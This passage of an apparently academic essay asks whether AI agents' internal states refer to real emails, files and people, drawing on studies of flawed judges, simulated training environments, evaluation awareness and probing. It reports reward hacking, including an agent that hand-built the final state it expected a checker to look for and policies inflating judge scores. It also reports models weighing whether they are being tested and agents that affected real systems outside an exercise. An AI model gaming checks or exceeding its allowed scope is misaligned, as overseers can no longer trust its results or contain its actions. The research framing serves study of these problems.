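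Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *ECHO*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but barely changed how well it predicted what the terminal would print. They measured this using 2,168 attempts by a stronger model on these and other tasks. The predictions improved sharply only when they added a loss on the terminal's output.

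The rewards may still have taught the model new distinctions about the terminal. The measurement averages over all the text that the terminal prints, much of which has little to do with the task, so a new distinction that changed the average by 0.007 bits would hardly show up. The mask also removes observations only as prediction targets. They remain in the model's input, so if reading bounce notices carefully leads to more reward, the updates can change how the model processes them.

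### How often checkers get it wrong

Many checkers misjudge what they inspect, though the examples so far have assumed they don't. Some can't be right, because the evidence they receive doesn't contain the answer. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that displays a total. The cell may contain a formula or a typed number, and the screenshot is the same either way. If the task was to enter a formula, no judge can tell from that screenshot whether the agent succeeded, however well it reads images.

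Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested whether it helps to let a judge inspect the software after the agent has finished. They compared judges' verdicts with those of programs that check each task on three benchmarks covering desktops, phones and websites. Three judges that saw only recorded screenshots agreed with the programs 62.5% to 65.2% of the time. Judges that could also send a second model to inspect the software agreed 68% to 70% of the time, whether the judge was a 4-billion-parameter model or GPT-5.4. After training to choose what to inspect and when to stop, the small judge agreed 74.1% of the time.

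Wrong passes matter more than wrong failures for what training selects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) explains that repeated rewards are enough to spread a mistake that the checker wrongly passes. When the model happens to produce something wrong and the checker accepts it, the update makes that output more likely. The model needn't know anything about the checker. A wrong failure also distorts training, but it doesn't reward the model for a bad result.

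In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human annotators to measure wrong passes on web tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that people considered failures but the judge passed. Staff annotators labelled one set of 140 attempts, and outside contractors labelled another set of 106.

| Judge | Model it runs on | Staff-labelled set | Contractor-labelled set |
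|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% |

The Universal Verifier is the team's own design, and the tradeoff for its low rate is that it also failed about a third of the attempts that people considered successful. Still, the table shows that the same agent could receive very different rewards depending on which judge its developers chose. With the older judges, an agent that only appeared to finish a task would often have earned the full reward.

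Checks written as programs also give wrong results. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task but the checker didn't detect it. In another 4.7% the task itself was broken, such as reporting the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. They examined only failures, so the audit doesn't measure how often these programs pass attempts that should fail.

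A checker can inspect the right object and still miss an error in it. Yang and colleagues built a check that reads the saved files and databases without seeing the agent's account of its work. It caught an agent that had saved only 8 of 14 events to a calendar, although a complete copy was in the Downloads folder. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Most of these had the right kind of file in the right place but with a wrong value in it, and the check often derived the same wrong value from the same source. Yang and colleagues used the check to decide when an agent could stop, not to train one. As a reward, it would have selected well for saving files in the right place but poorly for getting their contents right.

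### Learning to pass the check

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution, because the reward only partly specifies what the developers want. To create a programming task, for example, builders typically copy a whole code repository and revert it to a point before somebody fixed a bug. The agent is supposed to fix the bug itself, but it may try to recover the original fix from the copy.

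In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a computer-use policy on the verdicts of a model judge. The policy's score rose by 30.1 points when measured by the judge, but by only 5.1 points on the benchmark's own rule-based check. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from attempts that the judge accepted and the rule-based check did not.

The rules could explain part of the gap, since they sometimes reject good work. When Wan and colleagues ran a judge on about 1,000 attempts, its verdicts differed from the rules' on 71, and people who re-examined those 71 agreed with the judge more often than with the rules. But a disagreement rate of about 7% seems too low to explain a gap of 25 points, even allowing for the two figures coming from different attempts. The policy more likely learned to produce results that looked right to its judge.

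Not every model judge has this effect. The same team compared policies trained on their own judge, SeekJudge, with policies trained on the rules. Averaged over two models and three groups of tasks, the SeekJudge policies' success rate on new tasks was 3.3 points higher, even though the rules did the scoring. The policies trained on the rules did better on the tasks they had practised. This pattern could be ordinary overfitting to a small number of tasks, but we would also expect it if the policies trained on the rules had partly learned the peculiarities of particular checks.

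Reward hacking raises a difficulty for teleosemantics. Suppose that a judge often passes results that only look right, and that a policy learns to produce them. On the historical account of success that Williams takes from Shea, the policy succeeds each time it gets another such result passed, whatever the developers wanted. Its states would then have the function of tracking whether a task looks finished. Similarly, if a keeper raised generations of frogs and fed them whenever they struck at a pellet, it would eventually be odd to insist that the frogs' states still represented flies and that every strike at a pellet was a mistake.

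*Tmax* (2026) describes a case in which a model reasoned explicitly about the checker. A 9-billion-parameter terminal agent, trained with reinforcement learning, had to process some financial documents but couldn't find the original files. It wrote that it couldn't complete the task properly without them, reasoned that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state", and created by hand the result it expected the checker to look for. The attempt scored 0, and a light check of the agent's runs found only one other clear case of reward hacking, so this is weak evidence about what the training reinforced.

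The example is still useful for the question of reference, because to fake a result this way the agent had to distinguish processing the documents from leaving behind a state that would pass the check. It apparently represented the task and the checker separately, which an agent with a single internal state for "whatever gets rewarded" could not do. The agent may well have learned the distinction in pretraining, since people write a lot about tests and cheating.

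### Where this leaves the three positions

The evidence on judges gives some support to people who think that acting adds only more text. If a judge sees only screenshots or the agent's closing report, the email affects the reward, and therefore the weights, only through a description of it. Checks of the mailbox are harder for them to dismiss. If the mailbox alone determines the reward, and bounce notices are sometimes missing or fake, the agent does best by finding out what happened to the email, perhaps by opening the mail server's delivery log. Sceptics could then no longer say that training gave the agent no reason to distinguish the email from messages about it. To deny that the agent's states refer, they would have to rely on their arguments about intentions, experience or accountability.

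For externalists, the indeterminacy affects the agent's internal states but not its words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that we should assess models by theories of what makes words meaningful, such as Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, rather than by theories of mental content. On that approach, "delivered" means delivered because of how people use the word. If an agent trained against the Sent folder reports that a bounced email was delivered, its report is false, even though its training never penalised it. The approach settles whether the report is true but leaves open what the internal state behind it is about.

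According to teleosemantics, the answer depends on the details of training. A state can be about delivery if the rewards depended on delivery and training included enough cases in which delivery and its usual signs did not occur together. If the checker looked only in the Sent folder, the state is more plausibly about the copy in that folder. If two things the state could be about always occurred together in training, and neither explains the rewards better, a defender of the theory may have to accept that the state's content is indeterminate between them, as some already do for the frog.

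That concession may matter less than it seems to. The email in Okafor's mailbox and the copy in the Sent folder are both outside the model, so a state whose content is indeterminate between them would still be about something in the world. The indeterminacy is a more serious problem when one of the candidates is the wording of an observation or the look of a finished task, because a state that tracks those may carry no information about whether Okafor received the invoice.

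## Does training on simulated software yield concepts of real software?

In most agentic training, the Dana in the address book doesn't exist, so nobody could have received the invoice. Live software is awkward to train on because the attempts that NorthCUA's algorithm compares must all start from the same point. On a live mail account, eight attempts could send a real client eight emails, some of them meant for somebody else, and no one could take them back before the next batch. Builders therefore mostly use sandboxes, which differ a lot in how much of the real software they contain.

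### From live websites to invented replies

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that simulate software and other environments. It describes sources of training data ranging from real and expensive to artificial and cheap, with live websites at the expensive end. WebWorld collected 1.06 million records of actions on the real web and the pages that followed, but used them to train a model that predicts web pages, not to reward an agent.

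A self-hosted copy is working software that the builders run on their own machines. WebArena, the benchmark with the numbered buttons, uses such copies. Its shop, forum and code-hosting site respond to clicks much as public sites do, but orders placed in the shop are not shipped. Mock tools reproduce only the functions an agent needs and use invented data. AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, contains imitations of nine everyday apps, including Gmail and Venmo, filled with the messages and payments of about a hundred made-up people.

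One inexpensive way to simulate software is to have a language model write the environment's replies. In Simia, one of the systems that Li and colleagues describe, one model simulates the user, the agent and the software. Starting from a handful of recorded attempts, it produced more than 90,000 steps of training data without access to any real environment.

### What a copy contains

Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model needs to reproduce only the properties that matter for its purpose. Zhu's example is a model of the atmosphere that captures what forecasters need. Such a model contains no weather, and as Searle often remarked, a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Software is unusual because a good enough copy of a program is the program, running somewhere else. If builders copy a file system into a sandbox, the copy stores real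 bytes under real names, and deleting a file there really deletes it. An agent trained in that sandbox has dealt with files, so if acting can ground the concept "file", it can do so there.

Messages are a slightly harder case because those in a mock mailbox are real but have no real recipients. They are like the letters people still write to Sherlock Holmes, which are real letters although nobody of that name will read them. No reward in a mock mailbox therefore depends on reaching a person.

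Payments are missing for a different reason. A mock payment app lowers one balance and raises another, much as a bank's computers do, but the bank's numbers count as money because people and courts accept them as settling debts. An exact duplicate of the bank's software and records would still contain no money, so making the sandbox more technically accurate can give it files but not payments.

| | Live service | Self-hosted copy | Mock tools | Replies written by a language model |
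|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | real | real | sometimes only a database record | only a description |
| Message | real | real | real, but goes nowhere | only a description |
| Recipient | usually a person | an account with nobody behind it | invented | invented |
| Payment | money changes hands | none | invented balances change | only a description |

In the last column, there isn't even a file. When the simulating model writes "invoice deleted", nothing has been deleted. In the octopus example, this would mean that the second cable leads to another octopus. Sceptics who say that acting only adds more text seem to be right about this environment, even if they are wrong elsewhere.

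### Mock mail and Twin Earth

Suppose a model's agentic training used only mock mail, and its developers then connect it to a user's real account. Its first task is to send the March invoice to Okafor. An internal state that responded to the correct row of an invented address book during training now responds to Okafor's row in the real one, and the message reaches a person. What is that state about?

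Looking inside the model may not show whether its concepts refer to real software. If the mock mail program gave exactly the same replies and verdicts as a live one, training on either would produce the same weights, so any difference in what the two agents' states refer to would have to come from outside the weights. Similarly, in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, speakers' beliefs don't determine what "water" refers to.

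An externalist such as Koch can say that "recipient" means the same thing in the sandbox as it does when the model uses real email, because in both cases the word has the meaning it has in people's writing. Reports such as "I've emailed Dana" are false in the sandbox, or perhaps a kind of fiction, but they can be true once the email is real.

A strict version of teleosemantics implies that the state has the function of tracking mock rows, because those rows explain the rewards. The agent would then make a mistake with its first real email, much as a visitor from Earth does when she points at a lake on Twin Earth and says "water", since her word still refers to the liquid at home. Many philosophers think that if the visitor stayed for years, her word would come to refer to the local liquid. But developers often leave a deployed model's weights fixed. If only further selection could change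 what the state refers to, the state might keep referring to mock mail no matter how many clients received their invoices, which is hard to believe.

A defender of teleosemantics can avoid this result by choosing a broader category. "Jade" refers to two different minerals, and Millikan's frog represents food, whatever species of fly provides it. The mock rows helped the agent because they were address book entries, and their being mock was irrelevant. On this reading, the state was about address book entries in general, including Okafor's, so no switch is necessary. This seems the best answer for rows, files and buttons, but it doesn't extend to Okafor the person, because no person played the corresponding part in training.

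Another possibility is that the agent learned something like a placeholder, "whoever gets mail at this address", which stood for no one in the sandbox but stands for Okafor in the real account. This gives the right answer from the first email. But then the link to Okafor comes from the user's request and the mail system, much as the link for the bank's "SAMUEL" came from the customer's form. Training in the sandbox only taught the agent to use such links.

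Putnam also imagined a brain that had always lived in a vat, with a computer producing its experiences. He argued that its word "tree" would not refer to trees, but perhaps to whatever in the program caused its experiences of trees. A model trained from random weights only on mock mail would be in much the same position. A pretrained model is in a different position because it learned from text written by people in contact with the real world.

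On one view, recent selection determines a trait's function, which is why biologists say a penguin's flipper is for swimming even though it evolved from a wing. If this also applies to a pretrained model, long training on mock email might change an internal state's function from representing people to representing database rows, removing a connection to people that the model already had. The theory allows this, but it would be difficult to detect, and the agent might still send email perfectly well.

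### When a language model writes the replies

*From Word to World*, an earlier study by Yixia Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), examined how closely a language model can imitate five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to outside tools (StableToolBench). The team trained two small open models to predict the environment's next reply from the actions and replies so far. The training data for the first four environments were GPT-4o's attempts, 40,000 each for the chores, experiments and games and 70,000 for the shop. A prediction counted as correct only if the text matched exactly and the model was also right about whether the task had succeeded.

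Small errors can add up over a long episode, so Li and colleagues had seven agents work inside the simulation and then replayed the same actions in the original environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' usual success rate. A ratio of 1 means that the replayed actions succeeded as often, on average, as the agents usually do.

| Environment | Best prompted model, given three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Ratio over whole episodes |
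|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | not tested (single step) |

The figure for TextWorld is a lower bound, since two differently worded replies can describe the same situation. The shop was difficult because the model had to make up search results. When episodes began with real search results instead, the ratio with GPT-4o as the agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Weaker agents also lowered the ratio, because they took actions that seldom appeared in the recorded attempts. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent in the shop, the ratio was 0.16.

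These simulations imitate other programs well. "Real" in this study means the original software, since ALFWorld has no physical kitchen behind it and WebShop has no physical warehouse. We can't tell from the results how well a model could imitate Okafor, who might reply to an invoice by disputing it.

In the household and science tasks, the simulating model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as what was in a closed drawer. This matters for reference because a fixed starting description gives the agent something to keep track of, even if it is only a list. Without one, there is no fact about what the drawer contains until the model writes it. In a mailbox simulated that way, there would be no fact about whether an email had arrived until the agent looked. The agent's internal state couldn't track the delivery before then, and could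 at most anticipate what the simulator would write.

The simulating model also predicts whether the task has succeeded. If developers used that prediction as the reward, the reward would depend on the model's output and not on the state of any software. If a new version of the mail program stopped saving copies in the Sent folder, a simulator trained on the old version would still reward agents for acting as if the copies were there, just as the rater who hasn't heard that Poland moved its capital would still reward the old answer.

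Agents can nevertheless learn a good deal from such a simulator. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 successful attempts at the science tasks, taken either from the original environment or from the simulation, and it did equally well. Using 1,000 of each worked better than either alone. In the shop, simulated attempts were about as useful as the originals. For the household and science tasks, models that first learned to predict the environment's replies also ended up with higher success rates after reinforcement learning. (Gains on live software are another question.)

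So two agents could perform equally well in the same shop even if one learned from the shop's program and the other from a model's predictions about it. That model learned from records of the original program, so information about the program could pass through it to the second agent. Their equal success therefore doesn't seem to show that neither agent has a concept of the shop, as a sceptic might argue. For teleosemantics, though, the two agents' states may have different functions, which their success rates would not reveal.

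### Can a model tell a test from ordinary use?

A trainee pilot in a flight simulator knows there is no runway but can still think about runways while practising. Perhaps an agent could similarly treat the mock Dana as a stand-in for a person, but it would need some way to represent that this Dana isn't real. Researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use.

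Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a distinction between real use and tests inside six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activations as a direction and used it to separate real users' messages from test questions. In every model, at least one layer scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two of the models have published checkpoints from different stages of training, and both already had some of the distinction after pretraining. However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal score barely predicted which answers showed suspicion. Steering activations towards the "evaluator"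 side made three of the models write more text that suggested suspicion.

A probe can find such a difference even if the model represents nothing about testing, because test questions look different from ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote users' requests as benchmark-style questions, and a standard probe on one model classified 94.5% of them as tests. After Devbunova retrained the probe on examples in which format did not predict the label, the error rate fell to 7.2%, which suggests that the activations contain information besides format. But the conversational test items all came from one dataset, so the new probe may have partly learned to recognize a prompt's source.

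The models' own judgements of whether a conversation comes from a test are also only moderately good. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models on this task, and 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819. On prompts that separated format from purpose, the best score was 0.622.

Nayan and colleagues also sent 35 models harmful requests with different framings. The models complied 18.0% of the time with the original wording, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. The last two framings reduced compliance by similar amounts, although we might expect them to have opposite effects if the models were sorting situations into real ones and tests. The models may instead have been responding to whether their answers would have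 consequences.

The newest commercial models consider whether they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor models are weakening. In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

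This is a striking number, but every run was a test. To know whether the model can tell tests from ordinary use, we would need the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{considers a test} \mid \text{test})}{P(\text{considers a test} \mid \text{ordinary use})}$$

If the model wondered about tests in 5% of ordinary sessions, the ratio would be about 19, making its suspicion informative. At 96%, the ratio would be 1 and the suspicion would carry no information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) mention in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment, so the rate in ordinary sessions isn't zero. Also, a model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is.

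*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal readouts from the same model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The range for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. These transcripts also came from tests, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

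A model that outputs questions about whether it is being tested can distinguish staged from unstaged situations to some extent, at least in words. But acting in sandboxes may not have taught it to do so. If every training task uses mock mail, an agent gets the same reward whether or not it treats real and mock mail differently. The distinction more likely comes from text, which fits Heidari and colleagues' finding that it appears before post-training. Being in a test is also different from dealing with things that don't exist. An examiner could give the agent a real mailbox, and a novelist could ask it, outside any test, to write to a fictional character called Dana.

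### Did agents take real systems for part of the exercise?

During some tests, agents have affected real systems that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic at first said that, in its own cases, Claude models appeared to believe the real targets were part of the simulation. In September 2026 it revised this account and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

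One reason was that Mythos 5 judged the same evidence differently during the task and afterwards. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each system reply on its own, they classified 79% of the replies as evidence of a real system. The model's reasoning during the task had clearly done so for about 1%. Tools that turn activations into words also found a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 steps where the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Anthropic treats this signal as weak evidence, because such tools can produce made-up descriptions. Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated a separate case at AISI, likewise found that the model described real people as simulated while working but often gave a different answer when asked directly.

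Another model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. So an agent can believe that something is part of an exercise without believing that it is invented, and the official accounts support different answers for different models.

Anthropic also reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. Hints that the system was real made the model more likely to say so, but barely changed what it did. When Anthropic added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route. In the multi-turn reruns, another Claude model wrote the system's replies, so there was no live host. The model can evidently act on the difference between real and simulated systems, but in these reruns it was responding to a sentence about the host.

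## What probes and interventions find inside models that act

Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's reruns can't show whether anything inside the model was tracking the host itself or only the added sentence about it. Researchers can examine a model's activations for an answer, but they first have to decide what would count as a state that refers to something in the world.

### Four criteria

Suppose that a state in the invoice agent refers to Okafor's row in the address book. We would expect four things of it:

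- Researchers can read it out. The agent's activations reveal which row it is about to use.
- Changing it changes behaviour in the matching way. If researchers replace it with the state for Lindqvist's row, the email goes to Lindqvist.
- It follows the object when the description changes. The state is the same whether the user types "Dana" or "the client who owes us for March", and whether the harness shows the address book as a table or as a numbered list.
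- It can be wrong about the object. If a misleading note makes the agent mix up the two rows, the state is mistaken, and the mistake explains where the email goes.

The first two are close to the philosopher Cameron Yetman's account of representation. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman says that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but it fails the second condition if its owner can only use it to soak up spilled milk.

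Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text, and the third criterion bears on that question. A state that registers the letters "Dana Okafor" could meet the first two criteria, but it would disappear if the harness listed people by customer number. The fourth criterion comes from the earlier point that a theory of reference has to allow for misrepresentation. Even a state that met all four might not satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière, who would also ask how training produced it.

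### What a probe leaves open

A probe tests whether a state carries information. The amount of information that a state $R$ carries about a fact $z$ is

$$I(R; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the fact and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If the client is equally likely to be in either of two rows, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that picks the right row 90% of the time leaves at most 0.47 bits of it, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about where the client is.

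This measure allows for mistakes. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Dretske used a stricter notion of information, on which a state can carry the information that the client is in row 2 only if the client is in row 2. If representing meant carrying information in his sense, no state could misrepresent.

Probes can find information that a model never uses, because the model computes its activations from the prompt and they carry information about almost everything in it. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from other information in the activations. And if the client came first in every address book, a probe for "client" might be detecting "first row" instead.

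Interventions help with the first two problems, since changing a state the model doesn't use should not affect its behaviour. But interventions also need controls, because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will alter what a model does. Researchers should therefore check that the behaviour changes in the specific way they would expect if the state had its supposed content.

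### Othello-GPT

The best-known demonstration is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on 20 million transcripts of random legal games of Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Each move was a single token naming a square, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

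A nonlinear probe could tell from the activations whether a square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Probe results need a baseline because a probe can beat a constant answer even on a network that has learned nothing. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%, and a probe on a network with random weights got this down to about 26%.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This meets the second criterion and, in a way, the fourth, because the edited state misrepresented the real game and the model's predictions were wrong in the corresponding way. Researchers later found the same information in a simpler, linear form. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024),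 a linear edit is enough to change the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labels.

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) concludes from such results that a model's tokens are only an interface and that its world model is in the activations. That is a fair reply to the claim that such models learn only surface statistics. But in Othello the list of moves determines the board, so a model that processes the transcript perfectly can't be wrong about the position. An agent's context doesn't determine the state of a mailbox in this way, because an email can bounce without anything in the context changing.

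### Game simulators that learn from the screen

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two programs that learn to imitate Atari games so that a game-playing agent can practise inside the imitation. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion model, as many image generators do. Both learn from experience in the game by predicting what appears on the screen. Developers of language agents usually leave this kind of prediction out of the training loss.

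Zhang took 10,000 frames from each of the games Breakout and Pong and trained probes to recover the positions of the ball and paddles. The correct positions came from the console's memory, so the probes were trained to predict the state of the program and not just features of the picture. The table gives the results of linear probes for Breakout as $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that guess.

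| | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are weak evidence, because a probe can get them from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are better evidence. In IRIS, though, the component that turns frames into tokens already gives 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that follows adds only 0.02.

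To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang pushed its activations along the probe's direction by increasing amounts and measured how much the predictions changed. The size of the push correlated with the size of the change at about 0.97. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses the representation, but the correlation doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the matching place. The Othello experiment is stronger in this respect, since its predictions changed to fit a specific altered board. Zhang's test also lacks a comparison to pushes in random directions, so we can't tell whether the effect is specific to the ball's direction.

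### Attention heads that link a scene to a word

Neither of these experiments involves words. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for a link between words and what they describe. They used transcripts of children talking with their carers, which include notes on what is happening, such as a child asking for a new book. Wu and colleagues gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so nothing in the input indicated that the two tokens for "book" were related. They then trained small language models from scratch to predict the next token.

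In the test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". Wu and colleagues measured the model's surprisal for the spoken word "book" as the next token, and compared it with the surprisal when the same speech follows a note about a toy. Surprisal is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives the word, so lower surprisal means higher probability. They tested 100 nouns in 10 contexts each. The matching note lowered surprisal in transformers and in a newer type of network, but hardly lowered it in the LSTM, an older type that can't look back at individual earlier tokens.

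Wu and colleagues traced the effect to the middle layers, mainly layers 7 to 9 of 12. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another's. Some of them, which the paper calls aggregate heads, carried information from the word in the note to the point where the model was about to predict the spoken word. Switching those heads off raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. If surprisal is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right word fell from about 0.8% to 0.4%. Other heads, which collected information in earlier layers, also had the right attention pattern, but switching them off didn't hurt the prediction. Looking only at attention patterns would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about half of the mechanism.

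Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that symbol grounding can emerge in language models. In the main experiment, however, the "environment" is a note that a transcriber wrote, so the heads connect one word to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière would call this relational grounding. In *Test-Time Training Done Better* (2025), Ma describes a further control, which retrained a model after removing every stretch of text that contained both forms of the same word. The matching note still helped, but less than before. This rules out simple memorisation of pairs, as Ma intended. It also makes "relational" a more apt description, because a model that never saw the two forms together must have connected them through the other words each appears with. Sceptics say language models learn everything this way.

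In a version that is harder to dismiss, the team replaced the notes with image patches from a vision system that had learned without any text. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The link is still between a picture and a kind of thing, such as books, rather than one particular book.

An agent needs something similar when it copies a file's path from a directory listing into a command. If heads like these do the copying, they would be a good place to look for the agent's link to the file, or at least to the listing.

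### A map of the grid, and mistakes that fit it

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through square mazes 7 to 15 cells wide. The prompt showed the whole maze as text, with one token per cell. At each step, the model reasoned and then chose to go up, down, left or right.

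The researchers recorded activations before the model began to reason, at the last few tokens of the prompt, which are standard formatting and not part of the maze. A nonlinear probe used these activations to label every cell as agent, goal, wall or open space. Its accuracy averaged about 70% and reached 75.7% on mazes 11 cells wide, where a linear probe's accuracy was 39.1%. The nonlinear probe tended to mark several cells around the goal as the goal, but its best guess at the goal's location was on average less than two steps away, even in the largest mazes. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a separate probe for the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The information available in the activations apparently shifted from the layout of the maze to the next step.

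If a model acts on an internal map and that map is wrong, some of its bad moves should be good moves on the map. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze were optimal in the maze decoded from the model. The model seems to misrepresent the goal as being slightly away from its real position and to head for the wrong place.

There are two reasons for caution. One or two of the four directions are usually optimal on any map, so a bad move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance, and the 57.9% has no baseline for how often this happens. The decoded map also explains fewer of the model's moves overall than the real maze does (82.5% against about 87%). Depending on the maze's size, between 61% and 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze, so many of the map's errors come from the probe rather than the model.

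Interventions could help separate the two, but here they mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues copied activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere, and checked whether the model changed its move. Copying a single layer never worked in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once worked, but only at the tokens for the maze or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computed from the maze is nearly the same as showing it the other maze, so this doesn't show that the blurred map guides the model's moves.

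The maze didn't explain all of the model's behaviour. When the team added a useless key to mazes without a door, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The team suspects the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The whole maze was also in view at every step. When the team hid most of it, both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps and walked towards known dead ends. The team therefore left hidden mazes for later, though they are the closest parallel to a mailbox, where an agent has to keep track of things no longer on the screen.

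### An invented search box

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines an error that looks like a failure of reference, in which a web agent tries to use a page element that doesn't exist. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 300 tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received the task, a simplified text version of the page, its recent steps and a list of available actions, each with a selector (a string that identifies one element). The prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to produce any action outside the list. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were outside the list, and the researchers counted these as hallucinated.

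In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't in the list of page elements, although it could have clicked "Shop". Invented elements often had names like Search, Find or Explore. To trace their origin, the team used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. For invented elements, these words converged on the same few in the late layers, and at layer 24 the Chinese word for "search" commonly appeared before the English one. The model had apparently chosen searching as a strategy and then produced an element to match.

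Before the model had produced any of its reply, a linear probe at layer 18 predicted whether the coming action would be invented, with an AUC of 0.80. This means the probe scores a randomly chosen invented action higher than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. The signal became stronger as the model got closer to writing the selector.

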